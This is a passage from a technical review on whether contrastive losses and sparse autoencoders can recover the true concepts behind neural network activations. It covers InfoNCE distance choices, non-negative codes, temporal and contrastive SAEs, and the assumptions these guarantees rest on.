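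This argument fails for the L1 norm. If two decoder columns both equal the direction of gender, the encoder can split every gender change equally between them. The reconstruction and the L1 norm are the same as with one column, although the number of nonzero coordinates has doubled. The bound therefore doesn't stop a concept from spreading over several coordinates. Joshi and colleagues found that MCC dropped from about 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 on four sets of word pairs when the code had more coordinates than concepts, but they could not tell whether the extra coordinates had made the code more entangled.

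## Can the similarity function of a contrastive loss select the axes?

A sparse shift autoencoder keeps encoded shifts small, so training can select a wrong code that makes them smaller. InfoNCE, the loss that compares an input's true partner with random alternatives, avoids this problem. Under suitable assumptions, its optimal code reproduces the distances between the true concept vectors, so the loss penalizes shifts that are too small as well as shifts that are too large. Whether it also determines the axes depends on how it measures distance.

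### What InfoNCE matches

Here the similarity of two codes is −d(ẑ, ẑ′), where d is a distance that researchers choose. For an input x with code ẑ, the model gives each candidate partner x′ with code ẑ′ a probability proportional to exp(−d(ẑ, ẑ′)). InfoNCE is the cross-entropy of these probabilities, so the loss is lowest when the probabilities are correct.

Suppose one candidate is ten times as common among partners of x as among inputs in general, and another is twice as common. By Bayes' rule, the first is then five times as likely to be the partner. In general, the optimal encoder satisfies

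−d(ẑ, ẑ′) = log [p(x′ | x) / p(x′)] + c(x),

where p(x′ | x) is the density of x's partners and p(x′) is the density of random inputs. The term c(x) is free because it changes the scores of all candidates equally.

The ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on how the network distorts the concepts. If x is a smooth, invertible function of the concepts z, that function scales both densities by the same factor at x′, and the factor cancels. We can therefore replace x and x′ in the ratio with z and z′.

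### Which distances allow a rotation?

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, assume that the concepts are uniform over a convex region, such as a box, and that partners follow

p(z′ | z) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ |z′ᵢ − zᵢ|^p / σ^p).

The exponent p sets the shape of the distribution, with p = 1 giving Laplace shifts and p = 2 giving Gaussian ones. If the loss uses the same distance as the distribution, the optimal code provably preserves that distance and so must be linear in the concepts, apart from a constant. InfoNCE thus achieves linear identifiability from pairs alone, without the behaviour classes that Goyal and colleagues need.

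For p = 2, every rotation preserves distance, so the loss is the same for the copied code and one rotated by 45 degrees. For any other p of at least 1, Zimmermann and colleagues prove that the only remaining ambiguities are reordering, sign flips and rescaling. The rotation turns the shift (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), which raises its L1 length from 1 to 1.41 but leaves its ordinary (L2) length at 1. It turns the shift (1, 1) into (1.41, 0), which lowers its L1 length from 2 to 1.41. Either mismatch is enough to make the rotated code suboptimal under the L1 distance.

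A short argument rules out all other mixing for p = 1. Let u and v be the code shifts caused by raising the first and second concepts by one unit:

1. To preserve distance, u and v must each have an L1 length of 1, and both u + v and u − v must have a length of 2.
2. In each coordinate, |uᵢ + vᵢ| is at most |uᵢ| + |vᵢ|, and equals it only if uᵢ and vᵢ have the same sign or one of them is zero.
3. For |uᵢ − vᵢ| to reach the same maximum, they must have opposite signs or one of them must be zero.
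4. Both lengths can reach 2 only if every coordinate reaches both maxima. So one of uᵢ and vᵢ is zero, and no coordinate mixes the two concepts.

Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, use this argument for exponents below 1. Because it needs only changes of one unit, it also works for linear codes of two-valued concepts such as gender, which can mislead a sparse shift autoencoder. However, it requires pairs for which changing both concepts lowers the log-ratio by exactly as much as the two separate changes combined.

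The usual form of InfoNCE in image learning scales every code to length one and measures similarity by the dot product. For unit vectors, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u · v, so using the dot product is equivalent to using squared Euclidean distance, the case p = 2. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that this form of the loss recovers concepts on a sphere only up to an orthogonal map, which can be any rotation.

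### Sparsity as a prior on shifts

With p = 1, the loss assumes that partners usually differ by sparse or nearly sparse shifts. A shift of ordinary Euclidean length 4σ along one concept's axis has an L1 norm of 4σ, while an equally long shift that changes two concepts by the same amount has an L1 norm of 5.66σ. The Laplace distribution therefore makes the one-concept shift about five times as likely, whereas the Gaussian makes both equally likely. The negative logarithm of the Laplace density is the L1 norm divided by σ, plus a constant. Joshi and colleagues bound this same norm in practice, but here it describes how often the loss assumes each shift occurs.

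A Laplace shift is sparse in a weaker sense than a one-sparse shift, because it almost never leaves a concept exactly unchanged. Matthes and colleagues point out that the sparse case resembles the limit as the exponent approaches zero, and leave the connection for future work. In that limit, the distance becomes the number of changed concepts. But if σ stays fixed, the density also becomes flat everywhere except at zero, so sparse shifts don't become typical.

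The theorem requires that the distribution of shifts not be the same in every direction and that the loss use the matching distance, but it doesn't require sparsity. With p = 3, a shift that changes two concepts equally is more likely than an equally long shift in one concept, yet the axes are just as identifiable. Sparse shifts are one way to satisfy the first condition, and probably the easiest to justify for real data.

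### When the assumed shifts are wrong

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem with ten uniform concepts, which they passed through an invertible neural network with random weights. In one set of runs, the encoder could output only values inside a box, whose size it learned. In another, its outputs were unrestricted. The table gives the average MCC over five runs:

| True shifts | Distance in the loss | Code limited to a box | Unrestricted code |
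|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | p = 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| p = 3 | p = 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian | p = 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Laplace | p = 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The raw observations scored 0.47, so the two low scores are only a small improvement. In the last row, the data contain the information needed to find the axes, but the loss can't use it. The reverse mismatch also failed. With Gaussian shifts, p = 3 in the loss and an unrestricted code, the MCC was 0.44. Linear recovery was much more robust, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every test, including those with the wrong distance.

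The high scores for p = 2 in the box probably come from its shape. A square rotated by 45 degrees doesn't fit inside the original square unless it shrinks, which would change the distances. The shape helps select the axes only if the concepts fill a box out to its corners.

Rendered images gave the same pattern. Each showed an object whose position, rotation, colour and lighting depended on ten factors. With Gaussian shifts and p = 2, the MCC was 0.98 in a box and 0.55 without one, although the R² was above 0.96 in both cases. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead made partners by cropping and recolouring the same image, and used unit-length codes, the MCC and R² both fell to about 0.46.

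In these tests, the researchers chose how the partners differed. A more realistic test used outlines of pedestrians from driving videos, with nearby frames as partners. The factors behind these outlines mostly change sparsely from frame to frame. With unrestricted codes, the MCC was 0.77 for p = 1 and 0.58 for p = 2 when frames were 0.05 seconds apart, and 0.79 and 0.60 when they were 0.15 seconds apart. The L1 distance (p = 1) clearly helped on natural changes, which were not sampled from a Laplace distribution, but recovery was much worse than the near-perfect recovery on synthetic data.

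### Concepts that are correlated or unevenly distributed

Gender and occupation are neither uniform nor independent, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. Matthes and colleagues allow partners to follow

p(z′ | z) = Q(z′) exp(−d(z, z′)) / Z(z),

where Q can make some combinations of concepts more common than others, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The concepts themselves can have any distribution over a connected region. To account for this, they add two learned functions to the distance in the loss, one for each input in the pair.

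With these functions, the code distance minus the concept distance must have the form a(z) + b(z′) at the optimum, because every other term depends on only one of the two inputs. If z′ = z, both distances are zero, so b = −a and the difference is a(z) − a(z′). Swapping z and z′ reverses the sign of this difference, but distances are symmetric, so the difference must be zero. The code therefore preserves distance, as before, and the axes are identifiable for every positive exponent except 2.

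The same result holds for three other losses. *Noise-contrastive estimation* trains the model to tell true pairs from random ones, one pair at a time. The other two, a modified *spectral contrastive loss* and the *Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan objective*, have different formulas, but their optimal similarity is also the log-ratio above. So the distance used in the loss matters more for the axes than the type of contrastive loss.

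Matthes and colleagues tested this with ten concepts that were correlated in pairs and whose partners favoured certain combinations. With p = 1, InfoNCE reached an MCC of 0.999 and noise-contrastive estimation 0.99, but the spectral loss only 0.84, apparently because it is harder to optimise. When they replaced the two learned functions with constants, InfoNCE still reached 0.998. This suggests that the plain loss works despite some unevenness, although each result comes from only one or two runs.

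Recovery worsened for all four losses as the number of concepts grew or as partners became very similar. The problem with very similar partners is partly numerical. With ten concepts between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.05, the largest possible distance is 200 for p = 1 and 80,000 for p = 3, and a computer rounds the exponential of minus 80,000 to zero. Recovery also suffers when partners vary too much, as Zimmermann and colleagues found, because the encoder then can't distinguish them from random inputs.

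In practice, a user also has to choose the distance d without seeing the concepts. Matthes and colleagues call the assumption of a known distance a strong restriction and note that a distance may not describe the relation between real pairs at all.

### When some concepts vary more than others

Partners rarely differ equally in every concept. Cropping a photograph may change an object's position a lot but not its category. *InfoNCE* (Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with Gaussian-like shifts on a sphere. Each concept has its own weight Λᵢ in the distance, and partners differ less in concepts with larger weights.

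Rusak and colleagues gave five of ten concepts a weight of 5 and varied the weight of the others. Standard InfoNCE lost the more variable group almost completely, with an R² near 0. Its codes have length one, so the encoder can't compensate by stretching some coordinates and shrinking others. They therefore let the loss learn a weight for each code coordinate. This version, *AnInfoNCE*, recovered both groups.

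Learning the weights can also select the axes, even with p = 2. Take two concepts with weights 5 and 25, so that a shift (a, b) has the squared distance 5a² + 25b². In coordinates (s, t) rotated by 45 degrees, this becomes

15s² + 15t² + 20st, up to the sign of the last term.

A loss with one weight per coordinate can't produce the st term, so it can't match the rotated code to the data. If both weights were 5, the term would vanish and the loss could still match the rotated code. Rusak and colleagues prove that AnInfoNCE can mix concepts only if their weights are equal. If all the weights differ, every concept gets its own coordinate, even without sparse shifts. The proof requires codes of length one, because an unrestricted encoder could rescale the concepts until their weights were equal and then rotate them.

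Their main experiments don't test this last step, because they measure recovery by R², which doesn't change when the code is rotated. On handwritten digits from an image generator, with ten different weights between 5 and 50, AnInfoNCE reached an R² of 0.997, compared with 0.774 for InfoNCE. The AnInfoNCE code contained all the concepts, but R² doesn't measure whether they were on separate coordinates.

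Nobody knows the true concepts in real photographs, so Rusak and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could tell from the code which alterations an image had undergone. On CIFAR10, a set of small labelled photographs, its average accuracy rose from 58% to 81%, where guessing would give 50%. But accuracy at recognising the object fell from 91% to 88%, and from 68% to 59% on the larger ImageNet dataset. They attribute the trade-off mainly to the alterations, which don't produce the shifts that the loss assumes. In a test on digits, the distributions of some shifts had two separate peaks. When they sampled partners from the assumed distribution instead, the trade-off disappeared.

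### Requiring non-negative codes

Restricting the code itself can also exclude rotations. Suppose concepts are never negative, with zero meaning absent, and some inputs contain only one of them. A 45-degree rotation sends the concept vector (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), which a non-negative code can't contain. A map that preserves Euclidean distances and sends all non-negative vectors to non-negative vectors can only reorder the coordinates. Combining non-negativity with a loss that leaves only rotations undetermined would therefore fix the axes.

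*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) applies this constraint to image features and shows that the resulting objective is equivalent to *non-negative matrix factorisation*, a classical method that represents data as sums of non-negative parts. The learned codes were sparser and more disentangled than standard contrastive codes, with fewer than 10% of the coordinates active for each image.

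The random alternatives in a contrastive loss can share concepts with the input. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives the example of a bird and a plane against the same sky. The loss pushes their codes apart, which can suppress the coordinate for sky. The paper adds a learned gate that reduces the influence of such common features on the comparison. Losing a common concept could be serious for an audit of gender, since about half of random pairs of biographies share a gender.

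Zhou and Klindt prove a result for non-negative codes trained to predict classes, a setting closer to the behaviour loss L₁. Cross-entropy leaves every invertible linear map undetermined, including non-negative mixtures such as (z₁ + z₂, z₂), so non-negativity alone isn't enough. Besides the log-linear assumption, their theorem requires the following:

- Within each class, the concepts are independent and follow exponential distributions. The rates may differ between classes, but their product may not, and all classes are equally common.
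- The code is non-negative, has exactly as many coordinates as there are concepts, and has a fixed total variance within classes.
- Among the codes with the lowest cross-entropy, training selects the one with the smallest average squared length.

The last condition penalises mixing because non-negative concepts have positive means, which add up when a coordinate combines them. If two concepts have mean 1 and variance 1 within a class, a coordinate that copies one of them has an average square of 1 + 1² = 2. The blend (z₁ + z₂)/√2 also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.41, so its average square is 3. Every non-negative mixture similarly has a larger average square, so the optimal code has one concept per coordinate.

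Training alone doesn't reliably find this code. In the five-concept simulation, only three of ten runs with non-negative outputs reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million updates. Weight decay, which indirectly discourages large codes, raised this to ten out of ten at the strongest setting, with a median MCC of 0.987.

Zhou and Klindt then relaxed the assumptions one at a time, keeping the strong weight decay. Without any constraint on the sign of the code, the MCC was still 0.97. Giving the true concepts random signs lowered it much more, to 0.77 when each value had a 10% chance of changing sign and to 0.05 at 50%. In these experiments, non-negative concepts and weight decay mattered more than non-negative outputs. Non-negativity suits some concepts, such as whether a text mentions a husband, but others, such as positive versus negative sentiment, have no natural zero and would need two coordinates.

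### From raw inputs to frozen activations

Zimmermann, Matthes, Rusak and their colleagues train encoders on synthetic observations or images. An interpretability researcher would train one on the activations of a language model with fixed weights. The same theorems apply if the activations are an invertible function of the concepts, but this is now an assumption about the model as well as the data. No encoder can recover a concept that the model has discarded. Superposition can also violate the assumption when there are more concepts than activation coordinates.

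If the activations are linear in the concepts, a linear encoder is enough, and the distance only has to select the axes. A nonlinear encoder covers more cases but makes the result harder to interpret, because it might compute a concept from information about individual words even if the language model never combines that information itself. A high MCC would then show that the activations contain the concept, but not that the model uses it.

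The choice of pairs also determines which concepts the code contains. If partners share a concept no more often than random inputs do, it cancels from the log-ratio, and encoding it does not lower the loss. Pairing texts at random would therefore teach the encoder nothing, although a sparse shift autoencoder can use such pairs. Pairing two passages about the same person causes the opposite problem, because gender and usually occupation stay the same. For this case, Rusak and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that guarantees the fixed concepts are separated from the changing ones, but not from each other. Separating gender from occupation would require partners that agree on each more often than chance but not always. Zimmermann and colleagues could sample such changes in the position of a rendered object, but nobody can sample them in a real person's biography.

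## Do contrastive terms improve sparse autoencoders?

Some partners occur naturally in real text, such as the previous token or a translation of the same passage. Several research groups have trained sparse autoencoders with these partners by adding an InfoNCE term to the usual reconstruction loss. The resulting codes are more consistent across partners, and some are more useful. But none of the identifiability theorems covers the combined loss, which can be lower for an entangled code than for the correct one.

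### Pairing each token with the one before it

SAEs trained on language models often learn features for small details of a token. For example, one public SAE for the small open model Gemma2-2b has a feature for "The" at the start of a sentence. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) attribute this to training that treats every token as independent of its neighbours. This training ignores that in a sentence about photosynthesis, for instance, the topic stays the same from token to token while the part of speech changes.

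They model each activation vector as an invertible function of high-level factors, such as topic, and low-level factors, such as grammar. They make two assumptions about the data:

- *Temporal consistency*: any two tokens from the same sequence have similar high-level factors.
- *Hierarchy*: the high-level factors alone reconstruct the activations approximately, and the low-level factors supply the rest.

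A temporal SAE has about 16,000 code coordinates and assigns the first 20% to high-level features. It keeps an average of 20 coordinates active per token by setting all but the largest values in a batch to zero. If f(x) is the code of activation x, W the decoder matrix and b its constant, the reconstruction loss is

L_rec = ‖x − W_H f_H(x) − b‖² + ‖x − W f(x) − b‖²,

where the subscript H selects the high-level coordinates. The first term makes those coordinates reconstruct as much as they can alone, and the second uses the whole code. This follows the *Matryoshka SAE*, an earlier design with nested groups of features.

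For the contrastive term, take a batch of N pairs of adjacent tokens. Let u_i be the high-level code of the current token in pair i, v_i that of the previous token, and s their cosine similarity. Then

L_contr = −(1/N) Σ_i log [exp s(u_i, v_i) / Σ_j exp s(u_i, v_j)] − (1/N) Σ_i log [exp s(u_i, v_i) / Σ_j exp s(u_j, v_i)].

The first half picks out the previous token given the current one, and the second half picks out the current token given the previous one. Training minimises the sum of L_rec over the batch, plus α L_contr with α = 1, plus an auxiliary term that revives inactive coordinates. The contrastive term doesn't apply to the low-level coordinates, so they can fit whatever the high-level ones miss.

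### What the temporal term changed

Bhalla and colleagues compared temporal SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs that had the same 20–80 split, and with plain SAEs that used the same sparsity rule (BatchTopK). The Matryoshka SAE is close to a temporal SAE without the contrastive term. In the table, "jump" is the average of each feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activations. The description score measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a short description of the feature.

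| Model | Autoencoder | Variance explained | Jump, high-level | Jump, low-level | Jump, whole code | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Temporal | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160m | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160m | BatchTopK | 0.95 | – | – | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Gemma2-2b | Temporal | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Gemma2-2b | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
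| Gemma2-2b | BatchTopK | 0.76 | – | – | 0.13 | 0.83 |

The contrastive term hardly reduced reconstruction accuracy. It made the high-level features smoother and the low-level ones less smooth, but the smoothness of the code as a whole barely changed. So the term seems to have sorted features by how quickly they vary, which is what Bhalla and colleagues wanted.

The loss trains for something close to smoothness, so tests on other tasks are more informative. Bhalla and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes of exam questions. Classifiers trained on the temporal codes were clearly better than those trained on the other two at predicting a question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good at predicting a token's part of speech.

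The choice of partner affected these results. When they paired each token with a random earlier one, fewer than 25 tokens back, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11 and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. Replacing InfoNCE with a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring codes lowered accuracy by 0.07 on subjects and 0.10 on questions. (They label this test "No Contrastive", but it swaps one way of matching neighbours for another.)

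They also steered Gemma2-2b by raising the activation of 30 features, one at a time, and had a larger model grade the output for coherence and the presence of the intended concept. Temporal features gave the best combinations of coherence and concept presence, while strong steering with Matryoshka features often produced repeated tokens. The comparison isn't quite even, because the larger model graded each output against the description of the feature used to steer it. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the public SAE had narrower descriptions, which are harder to satisfy.

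The method also uses more memory. Each batch must hold the previous tokens' activations too, so fewer training examples fit. It also didn't reduce feature splitting. In Bhalla and colleagues' table, temporal SAEs average 2.19 split features and Matryoshka SAEs average 1.96, a difference well within the spread of the measurements, though they write that temporal SAEs have fewer.

*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) extended the method to video by pairing each image patch with the same patch in the next frame. In the activations of DINOv2, an image network, the average correlation of a feature with itself one frame later was 0.435. A standard SAE lowered it to 0.277, because a small change in the picture can change which coordinates are among the 64 largest. Adding the contrastive term raised it only to 0.299. A larger weight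 on the contrastive term, combined with nested groups of features, raised it to 0.462 but made reconstruction worse.

The contrastive term didn't make features easier to identify with one concept. The standard SAE scored 0.365 and the contrastive one 0.327 on how much a feature's most activating clips resemble one another. The contrastive SAE also took about twice as long to train.

### Contrasting one person with everyone else

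In *unlearning*, researchers try to remove particular information from a model without damaging the rest. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, do this for individual authors in TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictitious writers. They argue that a standard SAE has little incentive to represent one author separately. If the components of the activations are uncorrelated, and so are the errors in reconstructing them, the reconstruction loss is

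Σ_j E_j (1 − C_j),

where E_j is the average squared length of component j and C_j is the fraction of it that the SAE captures. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the three main background directions had about 329 times as much variance as the three main directions left in the target authors' activations after removing the background ones. On this rough estimate, capturing everything specific to the targets would improve the loss no more than capturing another 0.3% of the background.

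Their autoencoder, SCALPEL, therefore adds a contrastive term to the reconstruction loss and L1 penalty. They first rewrite the text about each target author in 16 formats and translate it into other languages and back, keeping names, dates and titles fixed. Every token gets its author's label. For token i, the contrastive loss is

ℓ_i = −log [A_i⁺ / (A_i⁺ + A_i⁻)],

where A_i⁺ is the sum of exp(s_ij/τ) over all tokens j in the batch with the same label, and A_i⁻ is the same sum over background tokens. The background consists of text about authors the model should remember and text from Wikipedia. Here s_ij is again cosine similarity, computed after multiplying each code entry by the length of its decoder column, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar codes from dissimilar ones. The full loss is

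E‖x − x̂‖² + λE‖ẑ‖₁ + βE[ℓ_i].

The main version splits the code into one block for structure that authors share and another for structure specific to the target authors. Each block has its own contrastive term. After training, Zehavi and colleagues score each coordinate by dividing its average activity on a target author by its average activity on the background. Whenever high-scoring coordinates are active, they subtract those coordinates' contributions from the model's activations.

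The table compares three versions on the Qwen model. The similarity gap is the average similarity between tokens about the same author, minus their average similarity to background tokens. The margin is the model's average probability of correct answers on questions it should still answer, minus the same average on questions it should forget. The table gives the margin for the best setting found during tuning.

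| Autoencoder | Similarity gap | Score of the top five features | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrastive term | −0.01 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| Contrastive, single code | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.53 |
| Contrastive, split code | 0.43 | 24.5 | 0.53 |

The contrastive term optimizes a quantity very close to the similarity gap, so it is unsurprising that the gap improved. The margin is better evidence that the features became more useful. Splitting the code raised the feature scores sixfold but left the margin unchanged, so greater selectivity may not help with unlearning beyond some point. The benefit was smaller for a Gemma model because the version without a contrastive term already reached 0.31, compared with 0.52 for the contrastive versions. In the final benchmark, SCALPEL was competitive with two methods that change the model's weights.

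But the contrastive versions also use author labels during training, while the standard SAE uses them only afterwards to select features. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from the contrastive loss and how much from training with the labels.

Zehavi and colleagues tested SCALPEL only on TOFU, using three models of about one to two billion parameters. They stress that it filters information as the model runs and does not erase it from the weights. Several target authors share features, so removing one might affect another.

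### More similar codes are not always interchangeable

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison, training the same SAE with and without an InfoNCE term at 78 layers across five language models. The models solved school math problems in six languages, and any two tokens from work on the same problem counted as partners.

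To test whether shared features do the same job in two languages, they took the coordinates active in both and replaced their values in one language with those from the other. They then measured the resulting change in the model's next-token probabilities per shared coordinate.

The codes became more similar across languages at nearly every layer, but they became more interchangeable only in some models. The contrastive SAE caused less disruption at all 25 layers of the two Qwen models, 7 of 17 layers in Llama and none of 16 in Gemma. In Gemma, the languages already shared about 90% of active features without the contrastive term. Bogdanov and Huang conclude that the term helps when sharing is moderate (15% to 60%), because it reduced disruption at 83% of layers in that range. Gemma and Llama have no layers in that range, so the 83% probably reflects something about the Qwen models as much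 as the level of sharing.

The measure can also favour the contrastive SAE simply because it has more shared coordinates. If the contrastive term raises their number from 60 to 80 and the total disruption stays the same, the disruption per coordinate falls by a quarter. This can't explain every result, though, because sharing also rose in Phi, the fifth model, where the benefits were mixed.

### Why the guarantees don't carry over

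Features can be more consistent or useful without matching the true concepts. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and treat recovering the true concepts as a separate question from whether features are interpretable, useful or faithful to the model's computations. Neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Zehavi and colleagues test their methods on synthetic activations with known concepts, where they could measure recovery directly.

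The theorems also don't apply to their losses, partly because the InfoNCE results assume that the code has as many coordinates as there are concepts. An SAE with more coordinates than concepts can spread one concept over two coordinates, as a sparse shift autoencoder can, and still preserve every distance. For example, two non-negative concepts could have the code directions (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

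Cosine similarity causes a second problem, because its range is often too small to match the log-ratio that the theorems require. SAE codes are non-negative, so their cosine similarity lies between 0 and 1. Without a temperature, as in the temporal SAE, the loss can assign one candidate at most e (about 2.7) times another's probability of being the true partner. But a token from the same biography may be thousands of times more likely to be the partner than one from an unrelated recipe. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 raises the limit to about 22,000, but cosine similarity still ignores a code's magnitude, and therefore how strongly a concept is present.

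Adjacent tokens, used as partners, don't meet the theorems' assumptions either. Concepts that partners always share can stay mixed with one another, and adjacent tokens almost always share their topic, author and style. Nobody knows how their remaining differences are distributed. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) describes it as an open question how to model an arbitrary distribution of this kind while keeping the similarity function simple. At best, then, we could expect the temporal loss to separate slowly changing features from quickly changing ones, which is roughly what Bhalla and colleagues observed.

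The random alternatives can also suppress concepts that they share with the input, such as the sky behind both the bird and the plane. In SCALPEL, this suppression is partly intended. Zehavi and colleagues prove that their contrastive term is lowest when the codes for all tokens about a target differ only in length and share no active coordinates with the background. Removing the target's features would then leave other people's features intact. The reconstruction loss helps preserve shared concepts, and the shared block provides a place to encode them.

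The alternatives can even favour an entangled code over the correct one when both reconstruct perfectly. Suppose a batch contains four passages, about biology or law and in English or French, one for each combination. A correct code has a coordinate for each topic and each language, two of which are active in any passage. An entangled code has one coordinate for each combination, such as biology in English. If both tokens in every pair have identical codes, the comparison is as follows:

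| Code | Active coordinates per passage | Reconstruction error | InfoNCE, each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate per concept | 2 | 0 | 0.95 |
| One coordinate per combination | 1 | 0 | 0.74 |

The entangled code is sparser, and its contrastive loss is lower because passages that share only a topic or a language no longer share a coordinate. Both codes need four coordinates here. With 20 topics and 5 languages, the correct code would need 25 coordinates and the entangled code would need 100, but a temporal SAE has more than 3,000 high-level coordinates. Real text varies in many more ways, so an SAE can't give every combination its own coordinate, but it may do this for common combinations.

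Excluding alternatives that share a concept with the input would remove this incentive. Zehavi and colleagues do something similar by not contrasting target authors with one another. Doing the same for topic or language would require labels for the concepts that the code is supposed to reveal.

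## What must be true of the data, and can it be checked?

The guarantees described so far rest on different assumptions. The table sets them side by side, leaving out technical conditions such as smoothness.

| Guarantee | What the learner observes | How concepts may differ within a pair | How activations or labels depend on concepts | What the researcher must know | What the code recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
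| Behaviour prediction alone | Inputs with behaviour classes | No pairs | Log-odds of the classes are linear in the concepts, and the class weights span all d dimensions | Number of concepts | Concepts, up to a linear map |
| Behaviour prediction with one-sparse matches | Inputs with behaviour classes | For every concept, two classes contain inputs that differ in it alone | As above | Number of concepts | Concepts, up to order and scale (claimed, but the printed losses don't ensure it) |
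| Known sparse shifts | Each input with several shifted versions | One concept changes, and the same shifts apply to every input | Observations are a one-to-one function of the concepts | Number of concepts, and which shift produced which version | Concepts, up to order and scale |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | Differences between activations | Several unknown concepts change by continuous amounts, and each sometimes changes while any given other one stays fixed | Activations are linear in the concepts | Number of concepts that ever change, and the average number per pair | Shifts, up to order and scale |
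| InfoNCE, non-Gaussian shifts | Inputs with partners | All concepts may change, by shifts of a known form | Observations are an invertible function of the concepts | Number of concepts, and the matching distance | Concepts, up to order and scale |
| InfoNCE, Gaussian shifts | Inputs with partners | All concepts may change, by Gaussian shifts | As above | As above | Concepts, up to a linear map |

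Researchers choose the pairs and the size of the code, so they can vary both and see the effects. The third and fourth columns describe concepts that nobody has observed, so most tests of them are indirect.

### Can the premises hold together?

Goyal and colleagues need behaviour classes that are log-linear and that differ in single concepts, but they don't check whether one set of classes can meet both requirements. As shown earlier, the income layout can't if both concepts are continuous. The high-income class borders both medium-income classes at a fixed level of pay. Medium-income men and medium-income women must therefore have the same weight on gender, so gender can't separate them.

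A log-linear model can still approximate this layout as closely as we like. Suppose gender measures how masculine a biography reads, and occupation measures pay. The medium band lies between pay levels −1 and 1, and the border between men and women is at gender 0. Each class c has the score w_c · z plus a constant, and the class with the highest score is the most likely. Let the weights on (gender, pay) be (10, 0) for medium men, (−10, 0) for medium women, (0, 1000) for the high class and (0, −1000) for the low class, with a constant of −1000 for the high and low classes and 0 for the other two. The border between the high class and medium men then rises by 0.01 in pay for each unit of gender. Such a small slope may not matter in practice, but the proof of linear recovery requires an exact match.

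Other layouts avoid the conflict. In the earlier four-class example, where the signs of two continuous concepts define the classes, the weight vectors (±t, ±t) put every border on an axis, and the weights of neighbouring classes differ in only one component.

Six discrete points also work. With gender coded as 0 or 1 and occupation as 0, 1 or 2, these scores reproduce the income classes:

| Class | Weight on gender | Weight on occupation | Constant |
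|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| Medium men | 2 | 4 | −3 |
| Medium women | −2 | 4 | −1 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A male accountant, at (1, 1), scores 0, 3, 1 and 0 for the four classes in order, so "medium men" scores highest. The correct class also scores highest at the other five points, and the weight differences span both dimensions. The high class and the medium men now differ in their weight on gender, but this is harmless because nobody has a gender value between 0 and 1. Occupation could also be continuous, since the border with the high class is at 1.75 for both men and women.

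A second conflict arises because a softmax gives every class a nonzero probability. It therefore can't match the true probabilities exactly when the concepts determine the class, as they do when Goyal and colleagues cluster the model's probabilities. If we instead draw the labels from a softmax, every class can occur at every concept vector, so no concept is strictly necessary for moving between classes.

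The premises are compatible only if they are read more loosely, with the softmax describing the drawn labels and the differentiating concepts describing the most likely class. The two readings are nearly the same for the six points. Multiplying every number in the table by five makes the right class at least 99% likely at each point.

### What a linear probe can miss

Sparse shift autoencoders require activations that are linear in the concepts. If a nonlinear classifier can predict a concept from the activations but a linear probe can't, that is evidence against linear encoding. A linear probe's success is much weaker evidence for it.

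For example, two yes-or-no concepts z₁ and z₂, coded as 0 and 1, could produce the activations (z₁, z₂, 3z₁z₂). A linear probe can recover either concept perfectly. But changing z₁ from 0 to 1 moves the activations by (1, 0, 0) when z₂ = 0 and by (1, 0, 3) when z₂ = 1. The cosine similarity of these two differences is only 0.32, so z₁ doesn't have a single direction that holds for both values of z₂.

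Comparing activation differences is a stricter test of linear encoding. If word pairs change only from English to French, linear encoding implies that all their activation differences are multiples of one vector. Joshi and colleagues argue in an appendix that encoding concepts linearly and shifting activations by a fixed vector are equivalent, so differences that point in widely varying directions would be evidence against both. They used the last layer for their main experiments, where they consider the theoretical case for linear encoding strongest. Using a middle layer would require repeating the test there.

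Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derived a test that doesn't need concept labels. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions and prove that, under further conditions on the data, sparse autoencoders of increasing size recover a growing set of the most common directions. Most features of a small autoencoder should therefore reappear in every larger one, contrary to the common view that features keep splitting into finer pieces.

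Researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 coordinates on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features found with roughly 4,000 coordinates had matches in all five larger sizes. The prediction that features would recur across sizes could have failed, so this result is better evidence than a successful probe. But it supports only the claim that some directions are stable, and those directions may not be human concepts. Embedding models may also encode text differently from the inner layers of a model that generates it.

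### Counting which concepts change together

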